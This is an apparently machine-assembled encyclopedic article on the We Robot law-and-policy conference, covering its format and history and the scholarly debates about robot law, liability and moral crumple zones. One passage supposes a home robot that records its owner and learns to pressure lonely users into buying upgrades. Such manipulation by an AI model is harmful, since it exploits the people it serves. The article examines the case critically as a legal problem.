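# We Robot: the annual law and policy conference on robotics and AI

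## How We Robot began and how it works

We Robot is an annual academic conference on how law and public policy should treat robots and artificial intelligence (AI). It began in April 2012 at the University of Miami School of Law, then moved among universities in the United States and Canada before going to Berlin for its 2026 edition. Most of the people who write and discuss its papers are academics, including lawyers, roboticists, philosophers and social scientists, but company staff and officials also attend. A normal edition has one day of workshops and two days of papers, with a single track so that everyone attends the same sessions. Usually a discussant, rather than the author, summarises and criticises each paper before the audience joins the discussion.

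### Why it started

A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at Miami, had spent most of his career on internet law. In KALW's *Keeping Robots In Line With The Law*, a 2014 radio report from the third conference, he complained that by the time lawyers arrive, "the standards are already baked". When he started writing about the internet in the mid-1990s, he recalled in GE's *Robot Law* (2016), its basic technical standards were already in place. Engineers had made choices about privacy, security and domain names whose legal consequences they could not have imagined. He thought robots might spread as widely as the internet had, and that their standards could still be changed.

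Froomkin's favourite illustration was the domain name system, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. He told a panel in 2015 that if "just one lawyer" had been present when engineers designed it, that lawyer would have spotted problems that people have argued over ever since. The journalist Wendy Grossman reported the exchange in *Multiplicity* (2015). Froomkin added that changes cost less at the start, when less equipment is in use and less money has been spent on it. Kristen Thomasen, a legal scholar on the same panel, compared this to the design of the car. She said its standard layout goes back to a French designer who liked the look of it. A designer thinking about safety, she said, would have put the brake under the driver's arm, because arms react faster than feet, but nobody could change that now.

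David Post, who led that panel, raised a difficulty with the case for early discussion. Anyone who intervenes early has to guess which problems will matter and leave the technology room to develop. He doubted that anyone in 1983 could have held a useful conversation about teenagers' privacy online. A conference is an easy way to address this difficulty, since it commits nobody to a rule.

Accounts of who founded We Robot differ. University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page credits Froomkin alone. Grossman, who has written up every edition but one, names Froomkin, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa as co-founders in net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). Calo's Stanford CIS biography, *Ryan Calo*, lists the same three and dates the founding to 2011, presumably the year they planned the conference. We Robot's 2012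 programme fits both accounts. Froomkin was program chair and opened the meeting, Calo moderated a panel, and Kerr co-wrote two papers. Over lunch on the second day, Froomkin led an open discussion of what the event should become.

### What the participants mean by a robot

Participants have never settled on one definition of a robot. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) found some consensus around a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. The law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart used a similar definition in the first paper on the first programme. Herbert Burkert's 2014 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes their definition of a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent", a built system that shows both physical and mental agency without being alive. Smart pointed out at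 the first meeting that an iPhone is cleverer than a washing machine or a robot vacuum cleaner but cannot affect the physical world.

Froomkin defined robots more broadly than Calo. In the GE interview, he counted software as a robot if it detects stimuli and responds in a way that affects the real world. His example was a stock-trading program, which Calo's wording excludes because it has no body. The organisers have tended to follow Froomkin's view. The University of Ottawa's *Call for Proposals* for the 2020 conference includes artificial intelligence among robots, and AI software has since taken up much of the agenda.

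Autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects its actions without a person directing each one. Froomkin thought that an assembly-line machine with no autonomy is still a robot, but that robots become legally interesting when they have some. Drones have varying degrees of autonomy. A pilot may steer one by hand, or enter a destination and let it fly there and back. Some drones return by themselves when they lose the control signal, and some steer around obstacles. As the pilot makes fewer of the decisions, it becomes harder to tell whose mistake caused a collision.

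### Hosts, dates and size

| Edition | Year | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2012 | University of Miami |
| 2nd | 2013 | Stanford |
| 3rd | 2014 | University of Miami |
| 4th | 2015 | University of Washington, Seattle |
| 5th | 2016 | University of Miami |
| 6th | 2017 | Yale |
| 7th | 2018 | Stanford |
| 8th | 2019 | University of Miami |
| 9th | 2020 | University of Ottawa (online) |
| 10th | 2021 | University of Miami |
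| 11th | 2022 | University of Washington, Seattle |
| 12th | 2023 | Boston University, with the MIT Media Lab |
| 13th | 2025 | University of Windsor, Ontario |
| 14th | 2026 | Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), Berlin |
| 15th | 2027 | University of Oxford (planned for 22 to 24 April) |

The table has no row for 2024, but Miami's list of past conferences includes "We Robot Europe" for that year. RAILS (2024), a German association, announced a one-day exchange between American and European scholars in Berlin on 17 October 2024, with members of the We Robot programme committee among the guests. Leiden University's *ERC Safe & Sound Project attends WE ROBOT Europe and presents paper* (2024) confirms that it took place. The We Robot (2025) call for papers, however, omits 2024 from its list of past conferences and numbers Berlin 2026 the 14th, which makes Windsor the 13th. Grossman explains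 that Covid had pushed the conference from April to September in 2020, and the organisers skipped a year to move it back. The October meeting is best understood as a side event. RAILS has called it the first European edition, but the We Robot website for 2026 calls the three days in April the "first full European edition".

Attendance has stayed modest. Solares and Desai (2014), in *We Robot 2014 Conference Focuses on Legal and Policy Issues*, counted more than 120 people in Miami. For Seattle in 2022, Bayes and Jenkins, of the company Everyday Robots, reported over 150, while The Columbian's *The AIs are here* (2022) reported 170. Elliott (2025), in *Windsor Law connects art and AI policy at 2025 We Robot conference*, reported more than 100 in Windsor. These figures show no steady growth, and the format, a general discussion in one room, would be hard to keep if attendance grew much. In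 2014 the committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers submitted.

### From abstract to discussion

A paper starts as an anonymous abstract. Abstracts for the Berlin conference had to be 500 to 1,000 words, plus up to five key references, and the organisers warned that they would reject anything longer unread. Authors leave out their names and institutions, and may not show drafts to committee members beforehand. Anonymity prevents an author's fame from getting a weak idea accepted. It also matters because committee members submit papers themselves. Three of the eleven papers on the 2023 programme, listed in Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023*, had a committee member as an author.

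The organisers admit that anonymity sometimes made it hard to judge whether the people behind an ambitious proposal had the experience or range of disciplines to deliver it. They could not even tell whether a proposal came from one author or a group. They now ask for each contributor's job title, such as "Associate Professor of Anthropology", on a separate sheet without names. This addresses the problem, but a title also reveals seniority, which anonymity would otherwise hide.

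An interdisciplinary programme committee then selects the papers. The final programme for Berlin listed 25 committee members, including lawyers, roboticists and a former German government official. A mixed committee favours papers that outsiders can follow, so narrow technical work is at a disadvantage. The Ottawa organisers told engineers that the committee would have "a difficult time judging" papers written for a small technical field. Organisers also encourage co-authors from different fields.

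The committee accepts papers on the basis of an abstract, and the full paper may not be written yet, so the rules encourage authors to finish on time. Authors who deliver on time pay no conference fee (€250 for ordinary participants in Berlin), and the organisers offer one presenter help with travel if funds allow. Late authors risk losing their place. In 2020 the organisers promised to post every paper a month before the meeting so that the discussant and everyone else could read it.

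Everyone else is expected to read the paper too. Stanford Law School's call for the 2018 conference described reading the papers as "a precondition of attendance". This means nobody has to spend the session explaining the paper, but the reading load is heavy. According to the Ottawa call, past papers had run from 4,000 to 50,000 words, and submissions under 20,000 were encouraged. Fifteen papers of 20,000 words come to 300,000 words, or about 20 hours of reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Some participants surely read only what interests them and rely on the discussant's summary more than the rules intend.

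The discussant speaks first, for at most 15 minutes under the 2018 rules and at most 10 under the 2020 rules. The talk should mostly make a few critical points. The author has up to five minutes to reply, and the discussant then moderates an open discussion for the rest of the session. In a one-hour session, the 2020 limits leave at least 45 minutes for open discussion, whereas most academic conferences give most of the time to presentations.

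Having a discussant open the session instead of the author prevents a lecture and brings in a second point of view immediately. Kate Darling, who studies how people respond to robots, wrote a paper for the 2015 conference about cases where treating robots as lifelike might help. Her discussant, the roboticist Ken Goldberg, raised a danger by citing reports of soldiers who had put themselves at risk to protect robots. He suggested designing machines to be "just anthropomorphic enough".

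A discussant who misreads the argument can skew the next hour of discussion, because the author has five minutes to correct the misreading and the discussant then chooses who speaks. The Stanford organisers looked for discussants partly through open applications with a CV, and expected to pay travel costs for discussants as well as presenters, which suggests that they took the role seriously. There were exceptions to the format. Builders who brought a robot demonstrated it themselves, and the Ottawa rules allowed authors to speak in occasional panels and lightning rounds.

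### The workshop day

On the day before the papers are presented, participants learn about each other's fields. In the best-known exercise, they act out a robot. The engineers Bill Smart and Cindy Grimm ran demonstrations of this kind for years, and Jason Millar and AJung Moon took over in 2025. net.wars' *Catoptromancy* describes their version, in which six people formed a robot that had to find a purple shirt. One person was the brain, four were sensors and one was a colour sensor. The sensors could detect things only as far as their outstretched fingertips and could pass very little information to the brain.

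A lawyer who has spent ten minutes playing the part of a fingertip sensor is less likely to assume that a machine "saw" the person it hit. A colour sensor, for example, sends only a stream of numbers, and under some lighting it reads a shiny green surface as white. Moon told of a student's robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres. Its sensor was slow, so the robot acted on old information and moved half a second too early, and the student had to insert a pause. Robots on show at the conference sometimes misread their surroundings too. In 2022, The Columbian reported, Amazon's Astro home robot got lost in the foyer of Seattle's law school because its light beam went straight through the glass walls.

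Teaching also goes in the other direction. In Windsor, three law professors gave an introduction to law using scenarios such as an autonomous vehicle that kills a cyclist, and participants worked out whether and how the machine changed the legal problem. The Berlin day was more conventional, with a panel on AI companions and sessions on robot literacy and robot ethics. The We Robot (2026) workshop programme also listed a visit to a robot lab.

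### Prizes

In 2018, We Robot offered two $2,000 prizes, one for the best paper overall and one for the best paper by an early-career academic. Only authors who had submitted on time could win. The current prize, the Ian R. Kerr Memorial Best Paper Award, is named after the conference's late co-founder. According to the University of Windsor's *We Robot 2025* page, a committee of five, including Calo and Darling, chose two winning papers in 2025, one by Clare Huntington on AI companions and family law and one by Katie Szilagyi and Marina Pavlović on contract theory and generative AI. The University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative and an anonymous donor paid for the award that year, according to the university's *Scholars at We Robot 2025* (2025).

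### One paper's route to Berlin

"Rethinking Robot Ownership", by Isaac Sheidlower, Tomo Lazovich, Harini Suresh and Serena Booth of Brown University, shows the timetable in practice. Abstracts were due on 17 November 2025. On its *We Robot will come to Berlin* page, RAILS promised authors an answer by mid-January 2026, about two months before full papers were due on 17 March. The final We Robot (2026) programme lists the paper in its own session on 25 April, from 9:30 to 10:30, with Calo as discussant. Participants had 39 days between the paper deadline and the session to read it and fourteen others.

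The paper compares three ways of distributing household robots. Families can buy them, companies can keep them and charge for their use, or libraries and cooperatives can lend them out. Brown University's *Isaac Sheidlower, CNTR PostDoc, to speak at at WeRobot 2026 in Berlin* (2026) explains why this is an engineering question as well as a legal one. A family's own robot has years to adapt to the household, while a borrowed one may have only an afternoon and a single task, so the two need different research on how a robot should learn from its users. Ownership also affects the legal consequences when a robot does harm. Computer scientists wrote the paper and a law professor opened its discussion, which is the pairing Froomkin wanted in 2012.

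In Berlin, authors most likely gave at least a short talk, and the organisers had relaxed the old rule that authors do not present. The programme lists "individual paper presentations", Brown announced that Sheidlower would "discuss and present" the work, and neither the 2023 call nor the one for Berlin repeats the rule. However, the programme and the announcement were written before the event, so they are evidence only of what was planned. Every session in Berlin also had a discussant, and people use "present" loosely for any appearance at a conference.

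### How much time a paper gets

Fewer papers now have a session to themselves. Single-paper sessions lasted 75 minutes in 2012, and an hour was standard by 2023. In Berlin, only four of the fifteen papers had an hour each, and the rest shared two-hour panels. The programmes only partly support the view that this trend has diluted the original idea. The averages below are the total time for papers divided by the number of papers. They exclude demonstrations, posters and, for 2012, three single talks without a discussant.

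| Year | Papers | With their own session | In shared sessions | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12 | 5 (75 minutes) | 7 (about 23 to 30 minutes each) | 46 minutes |
| 2023 | 11 | 7 (60 minutes) | 4 (about 38 minutes each) | 52 minutes |
| 2025 | 14 | 7 (60 minutes) | 7 (30 to 38 minutes each) | 47 minutes |
| 2026 | 15 | 4 (60 minutes) | 11 (40 to 60 minutes each) | 48 minutes |

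The average time per paper has hardly changed, because the first conference also had crowded panels, one of them with four papers in 90 minutes, but the time is now distributed differently. A panel paper in Berlin got more time than one in 2012, but far more papers were in panels, and each panel had one discussant for all its papers. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, had to cover a paper on negligence, one on the hidden rules of AI models and a review of audits in a single session. If a discussant spends ten minutes on each of three papers and each author replies for five, the audience has 75 minutes left, or 25 per paper, compared with 45 for a paper with its own hour. Talks by the authors would reduce that time further.

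The organisers have tightened the entry rules for We Robot 2027 in Oxford. Abstracts are due on 5 October 2026, and the maximum length has been cut to 750 words. Each person may submit one abstract as sole author and three as co-author. Authors must also declare whether and how they used AI in the submission. The organisers may run papers through AI-detection software, but they will treat the result as "instructive but not determinative". That caution is sensible because detectors can wrongly flag human prose, but it means the disclosure rule depends largely on the honesty of authors whose names reviewers do not see.

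## Whether robots need law of their own

Many We Robot papers address whether robots need law of their own or whether the existing rules on products, privacy and injuries are enough. Lawyers had the same argument about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a course on "The Law of the Horse". Plenty of lawsuits involve horse sales or people kicked by horses, but the rules come from general subjects such as contract and negligence.

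Robots already have some law of their own. Calo pointed out that by 2015 dozens of American states had laws on drones, driverless cars or other robots. The dispute is about whether robots also call for changes across many areas of law at once, a new government agency or a separate field of study.

### Choosing a metaphor

Richards and Smart opened the debate in 2012 with a paper that contains very little law. Burkert's review in Jotwell considered this a strength, because Richards and Smart first ask how lawyers come to understand a new machine. They answer that lawyers compare it with something the law already covers, and that this comparison then determines much of how the law treats the machine.

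Calo uses email as a simple example. An American court deciding how far the constitution protects email from a police search can compare it to a postcard or a sealed letter. Anyone who handles a postcard can read it, so the sender can expect little privacy. A sealed letter gets more protection. The outcome depends on which comparison the court chooses, even though the technology is the same.

Richards and Smart reject outright the idea that a robot is a kind of person, which they call the "Android Fallacy", and they see no meaningful difference between humanoid robots and others. Engineers encourage the mistake when they call cameras "eyes" or say that a robot is "scared" of an obstacle, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* A legislator who pictures a person may ask what the robot decided, when the useful question is what its maker and user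 did. Smart and Richards (2015), in *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, addressed the warning to engineers because the lawyers who write the legislation will rely on how engineers describe their machines.

Richards and Smart prefer to call robots tools, but that is also a metaphor, and an incomplete one. They admit that as a robot's autonomy increases, it gets harder to connect the user's commands with what the robot does, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a simple tool like a hammer. Their definition of a robot also calls it an "agent", a word that lawyers normally apply to people.

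### Three qualities of robots

Calo (2014) argued in *Robotics and the New Cyberlaw*, a post with the same title as his draft paper of that year, that the internet's unusual features had produced the main questions of internet law. For instance, because distance hardly matters online, some courts had to rethink when they could hear a case against someone far away. He expected robots to raise different questions because they have different features, and the published paper names three of those features.

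**Embodiment** means that software can act physically on the world and so can injure people. If a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript, the writer is unlikely to sue, because American courts limit claims for purely financial loss. Calo argues that such limits helped the digital economy grow. The limits do not apply to physical injury, so a company has much less protection if its faulty code causes a robot arm to hurt someone.

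**Emergence** means useful behaviour that nobody could fully predict. Calo prefers this word to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine has intentions. In one of his examples, an unmanned American submarine steers itself. International law gives ships certain rights of passage on the assumption that a state controls the vessel and its crew, so China could argue that the submarine is not a "vessel" and has no such rights.

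**Social valence** means that people respond to robots somewhat as they respond to living things. In Iraq, a soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. American injury law can compensate people hurt while rescuing another person, but not people hurt while rescuing their possessions, which legally include pets. Calo asks whether this distinction is still reasonable when people form deep and predictable attachments to machines. He thinks the law will need a category between person and object.

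Calo calls a technology "exceptional" if lawmakers must systematically change laws or institutions to keep or replace an existing balance of values. Railways qualify because they helped make negligence a standard test of liability, and radio qualifies because it led to a new federal commission. He thought robots would qualify too, and proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to advise other agencies. Among other evidence, he cited the Department of Transportation, which had to bring in NASA engineers to investigate whether faulty software had made Toyota cars accelerate.

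The Toyota case also supports the opposite conclusion, because the department borrowed the experts it needed without a new agency. Calo acknowledges that the internet, his main comparison, never got its own federal agency either. Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) raised a more basic objection, that a robot may be only "a computer in a special case". Rules about robots would then be a small part of the rules about what computers may run. This is a fair argument against a separate field, but it does not address the point about injury, since courts treat physical injury differently from lost data, whatever kind of computer caused it.

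### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, agreed with much of Calo's account of the problems. But in *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) rejected the idea behind it, that a technology has essential qualities apart from how people use it. In 1991 people used the internet mostly for email and exchanging files, and its essential qualities might have seemed to be that users were anonymous and borders didn't matter. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that true anonymity was rarer than people had thought. A few years later, the internet's most striking feature was how easily strangers could use it to organise joint projects. A law designed around the internet of 1991 would soon have been out of date.

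Balkin applied the same reasoning to embodiment, arguing that physical injury stands out to lawyers because courts and Congress had already limited liability for most other harm from software. It would stand out less under different liability rules. In related work, *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, Kaminski (2022) argued that the way people use a technology can change the situation policymakers imagine when they debate a rule.

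In place of social valence, Balkin proposed the substitution effect, in which people let a machine stand in for a person or an animal, but only in some settings and for some purposes. He compares it to using margarine to get the pleasure of butter without all the calories. The substitution can be emotional, as when a soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot, or calculated, as when a government sends robots to war because they have no families and do not come home in body bags. Because the substitution is only partial, people can drop it when it no longer suits them. Balkin expects people to claim credit for what their machines create but deny responsibility for the damage those machines cause. A fixed legal category halfway between person and object would not prevent this, since an owner could still argue that the machine was more like a person or more like an object, depending on which was more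 convenient.

Calo and Balkin are closer than their exchange suggests. Calo had already written that the experiences a technology makes possible matter more to law than its precise design. In *The Scale and the Reactor*, Calo (2022) later welcomed law professors' growing use of science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society affect each other. The remaining difference is practical. Calo would build a field and perhaps an agency around three qualities, while Balkin expects any such list to go out of date. The history of the internet supports Balkin's expectation and is a reason to prefer rules that lawmakers can easily revise.

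### Existing law and large numbers

Suzie Dunn, a Canadian legal scholar, took a more modest position at the 2025 workshop. According to net.wars, she said that new technology often requires lawyers to reinterpret existing law and, above all, to enforce it. In many cases, criminal law already covers online conduct, but people in the legal system have to learn how to apply it.

One of the scenarios that Dunn and Katie Szilagyi gave participants shows where this may fall short. An automated visa system turns away a refugee because facial recognition software has identified her in pictures of an illegal LGBTQ protest in her own country. Judges have long experience with persecution claims, but she also needs to find out how the system reached its decision. Grossman notes that the EU's AI Act deals with such cases by giving people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions. That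 right came from new legislation, though the legislation is not specific to robots.

McKenna and Hartzog (2023), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law*, brought a different question to We Robot, which is how much of an activity there is. The final version, McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, no longer mentions robots in its title, which suits an argument that applies to any technology. They distinguish two effects of growth:

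- **"Scale is more"** means that the same kind of harm increases. In the simplest case, if one privacy violation does harm *x*, a thousand violations do 1,000*x*. Penalties often work this way, such as $10,000 for each victim of wiretapping.
- **"Scale is different"** means that a new kind of effect appears above some level. Vaccinating 80% of the people needed for herd immunity does not produce 80% of herd immunity.

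A few delivery robots on a pavement are annoying, but enough of them can change the character of a neighbourhood where people walk. An arbitrary hiring rule keeps an applicant out of one job if a single employer uses it, but can keep them out of a career if it is built into software that every employer uses. McKenna and Hartzog conclude that lawmakers should "start with scale" instead of working outwards from a single transaction.

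This can also mean less regulation. Quiet electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. Once most cars are electric, pedestrians will probably stop relying on the sound, and the danger that justified the rule may fade. The theory's weakness is that it gives no way to find the level at which effects change. McKenna and Hartzog admit that the difference is sometimes unclear until it appears, so a legislature that acts early is partly guessing.

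### Protecting robots from people

Kate Darling's 2012 paper, *Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots*, drew a more controversial conclusion from people's attachment to machines. As Calo summarises it, she considers giving social robots limited legal rights, or at least banning their abuse, even though nobody rationally believes they are alive. Watching someone abuse a lifelike machine can distress people, and a society may not want to tolerate cruelty towards something it thinks of as almost human. Another reason is the known link between abusing animals and abusing people. In some places, officers who respond to a report of animal abuse must call child welfare services if children live in the house. Nobody had shown a similar link for robots when Calo wrote.

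In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject the question of whether robots should have rights. They see robots as artefacts through which people act on the world and each other, so rights can be neither granted nor denied to them. They argue that the debate distracts from harm AI already does to people, including biased decisions, exploited labour and loss of privacy. This harm falls hardest on the least powerful people, and the companies responsible often avoid accountability.

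Birhane and van Dijk's objection is stronger against rights for a robot's own sake than against Darling's proposal, which is also based on human welfare. A ban on torturing a robot dog in front of children, for example, would be meant to protect the children. But Darling's proposal needs evidence that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to others. Without it, the proposal relies on preventing distress and protecting public decency, which are weak grounds for restricting what people do in private with their own property. Birhane and van Dijk's claim that debating robot rights draws attention away from exploited workers also needs evidence, since a scholar who writes about robot abuse might not otherwise have written about those workers.

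### A home robot that sells upgrades

Suppose a home robot records its owner and uses what it learns to persuade the owner to buy an upgrade. Grossman's net.wars summary of the 2015 We Robot conference mentions a similar case, a robot pet dog that begs its owner for a better subscription. Each theory leads to a different prediction about such a robot.

On Richards and Smart's view, a court should treat a robot dog that makes a sales pitch as a camera, a microphone and a company's sales program, and should not ask what the robot wanted. The same pitch on a tablet should lead to the same result. However, the company may have chosen the dog shape because people find a dog harder to refuse. A court can treat the shape as part of the sales technique without mistaking the robot for a living thing, but the shape would then matter to the result.

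Calo's theory predicts that privacy law will miss part of the harm. Internet lawyers usually look for privacy problems in how information is collected, used and shared, but a robot can make people feel watched at home even when it records nothing. Emergence adds a difficulty if the robot learned by trial and error that begging works best on evenings when people feel lonely. In that case, no employee chose the tactic, so a rule that requires intent to deceive might not apply. Embodiment adds almost nothing here because nobody is physically injured.

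Balkin's theory predicts that a company will market a companion robot as a friend, then argue in court that it is an appliance. He notes that people feel betrayed when such a robot sends their data to a company, though they would never think a camera could betray them. He focuses on the people who deploy the machine rather than the machine itself, which here means asking how the company treated its customer.

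Dunn's approach would start with existing rules on recording and misleading sales, then turn to whether anyone will enforce them over a small purchase. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) separates legal gaps, where no rule clearly applies, from overlaps, where more than one does. The recording is probably an overlap, since privacy and consumer law could both cover it, while the feeling that an idle robot is watching is closer to a gap.

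McKenna and Hartzog compare a salesperson who talks someone into an unnecessary shirt with an interface that works on billions of people at once. Each robot owner may lose only the price of an upgrade, too little to justify a lawsuit. A class action can combine those losses but need not help anyone outside the class. The robot also records guests, and the company can use what it learns from owners to influence people who never bought one. Their theory therefore supports court orders that change the product, or an agency that can make rules without first proving harm to a particular person.

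Dunn's approach is probably enough for a single dishonest sale, and it needs no theory of robots. It works less well when the losses are small and spread across many people. McKenna and Hartzog explain more about those cases than Calo does, because the problem would be much the same if the product were an app.

An AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could do almost everything in this example through a phone. This weakens embodiment as a way to define the subject. Calo partly conceded the point in 2015, when he imagined a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit. He wrote that only "a somewhat arbitrary purism" would deny that it acts on the world. Balkin added that trading software can do catastrophic damage without touching anyone.

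Whether a system has a physical body still helps predict how a lawsuit will turn out. Under current liability rules, an owner whose robot breaks their wrist has a better chance of winning in court than one whose software agent wastes their money.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the novelty lies in the machine or in its use. For social valence, researchers could test this by having a robot, a smart speaker and a phone deliver the same sales pitch, while varying the setting and how each device is introduced. The results would support Calo if the robot sold more in every setting and still did so months later, and Balkin if they depended mostly on the setting.

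The evidence is mixed. Calo cites a Stanford study in which people who worked through a robot shared more of the blame and praise with it when it looked more human, which suggests that design matters. He also cites a study of an honesty box for coffee, in which a picture of eyes above the box affected whether people paid, as much in the ninth week as in the second. This supports his view that such reactions last, but it also shows that they don't depend on a robot.

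The other main disagreement is whether courts can adapt in time. Calo reports the law professor Mark Lemley's view that courts applied old rules on jurisdiction to the internet with some agility. One early case held that an interactive website could expose its owner to a lawsuit in another state, but a passive one could not. Some courts followed this rule and others drew the line elsewhere. Congress also changed the law, however, with a 1996 statute that protected websites from liability for what their users say.

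McKenna and Hartzog cite facial recognition as a warning. Regulators hesitate to act because they cannot point to a specific harm to an individual, while the technology becomes routine in phones, doorbells and airports. Calo has called the result "watchful paralysis".

Researchers could also measure this by recording, for each new kind of home robot, when sales began, when the first binding court decision came, and how many households owned one by then. If the decisions came while companies could still change their designs cheaply, and the companies did so, existing law would be adequate. If claims kept failing because each owner's loss was too small, giving the courts more time would not help, and legislatures would have to act.

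## Who answers when an autonomous machine does harm

A case at the 2025 workshop involved an autonomous vehicle that kills a cyclist. net.wars expected everyone involved to blame someone else, most likely the human driver. The family might also sue the carmaker, the software supplier or the company running the fleet. Whether any of them has to pay depends first on the liability rule.

### The liability rules

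Under **negligence**, a party pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under **strict liability** it pays even if it took reasonable care. **Product liability** covers harm from defective products. In the United States it is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it strict. If one car leaves the factory with a bolt missing, the maker is liable for the resulting harm however careful it was. If the whole model has a dangerous design, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. That test weighs costs against benefits, much as negligence does.

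Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a precaution costs $100 per car per year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected yearly harm falls from $300 to $100 per car. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $200 of expected harm for $100.

| Rule | Firm's cost without the precaution | Firm's cost with it | Expected harm left with victims after the precaution |
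|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $300 | $100 | $100 |
| Strict liability | $300 | $200 | $0 |

Both rules give the firm a reason to take the precaution, but they differ in who bears the remaining $100 of harm. The table also assumes that victims can always prove carelessness. If they can prove it in only one case in four, a careless firm expects to pay $75 under negligence and saves money by skipping the precaution. Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it must still prove that the car caused the death.

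Disagreements about the right rule are mostly about how predictable the harm is, who controls the machine, and who can best bear the loss.

### The case for ordinary injury law

F. Patrick Hubbard, a professor of injury law at the University of South Carolina, defended the existing rules at the first We Robot. The published version, *Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard, 2014), argues that American courts already balance safety against innovation. A seller pays if a safer approach would have cost less than the injuries it would have prevented; otherwise, victims bear the loss.

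On this view, the cyclist's family would sue the maker over the car's design. If a reasonable alternative design would have saved the cyclist, the maker could not avoid liability by showing that its cars are safer on average than human drivers. But it would not be enough for the family to show that a human would have braked in time, because every design involves trade-offs, and a system that is as safe overall as the alternatives will still do worse in some situations.

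Software makes the test harder to apply. If the maker finds the error after the crash and corrects it with an update, the update shows that a better program was possible. But a car may contain 100 million lines of code, so Hubbard would let the maker argue that no reasonable programmer could have found the error before the sale.

Hubbard's evidence that liability has not held back innovation is fairly good. Patients had filed about fifty suits against the maker of the da Vinci surgical system, and the company remained successful. Carmakers faced lawsuits over cruise control and kept automating their cars. His evidence is weaker on whether victims receive compensation. He concedes that product cases need expensive experts, so lawyers bring them only when the damages are high. A cyclist with a broken wrist could easily sue a careless driver, but might have no affordable claim against a carmaker.

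According to Blackman's (2012) notes in *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”*, the discussant, Samir Chopra, asked about harder cases, such as injuries that emerge from several robots acting together, and about dividing fault among the suppliers of their parts. He thought victims might ask legislatures to make such cases easier to prove, which is roughly what the European Union has since done.

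### When the machine knows better

Hubbard's approach requires a victim to find something wrong with the product. Jason Millar and Ian Kerr, who also spoke in 2012, doubted that there would always be something to find. *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* begins with Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's programmers understood its code but could not predict its answers, because these also depended on a vast and changing body of text. Such a system can give a wrong answer without malfunctioning.

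Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined task better than the average human expert. They conclude that when a doctor and an expert robot disagree and there is no time to work out why, the robot's answer should prevail. A doctor who overrides the robot and turns out to be right was lucky, because the doctor had no way at the time to tell that case from those in which overriding it would have hurt the patient.

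They imagine a robot that is right nine times in ten and a human who is right seven times in ten. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the errors are independent, the two will disagree in 34% of cases, and the robot will be right in about four-fifths of those. This supports deferring to the robot as a general policy, but not when people can anticipate its errors. A driver who knows that the car misreads the road in low sun has a good reason to take over then, whatever the car's average record.

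Deferring to a robot creates a problem when someone sues. A doctor who makes a fatal mistake can explain the decision, and other doctors can judge it. A hospital that relied on a robot may have only the robot's track record to offer. The hospital can use that record to explain why it trusted the robot, but not why the robot made a mistake with this patient. Millar and Kerr identify the problem but don't propose a liability rule to solve it.

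The car's excellent record could make it hard for the cyclist's family to hold either the passenger or the maker liable. A passenger who left the driving to a car with such a record acted reasonably, and the maker can cite the same record in its own defense. Hubbard argues that a good record does not excuse a design the maker could have improved, but this helps the family only if their experts can identify the improvement.

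### Blaming the nearest person

People often avoid the difficulty by blaming whoever was closest to the machine, a pattern Madeleine Clare Elish named at the 2016 conference. Companies promise that a human in the loop can always overrule the automation, according to *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the University of Miami School of Law's announcement of her session. After an accident, that person can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame despite having had little control. Elish (2019) wrote in *Moral Crumple Zones* that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the operator.

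One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that cooled the system. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the cooling water level. Operators inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and designers had left out the information the operators needed.

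The crash of Air France Flight 447 is the clearest example in Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an account of the conference paper. In 2009 the plane flew into a storm between Brazil and France, and ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. Because of automation, the pilots had little practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over at the most difficult moment.

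Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. Her argument is about how much of the blame they received. Much of her evidence on Three Mile Island comes from news coverage, and blame in the news is not the same as legal liability. However, courts have sometimes reasoned similarly. Hubbard cites a 1949 case in which a judge found the operator of a plane "under robot control" negligent for not watching for other aircraft.

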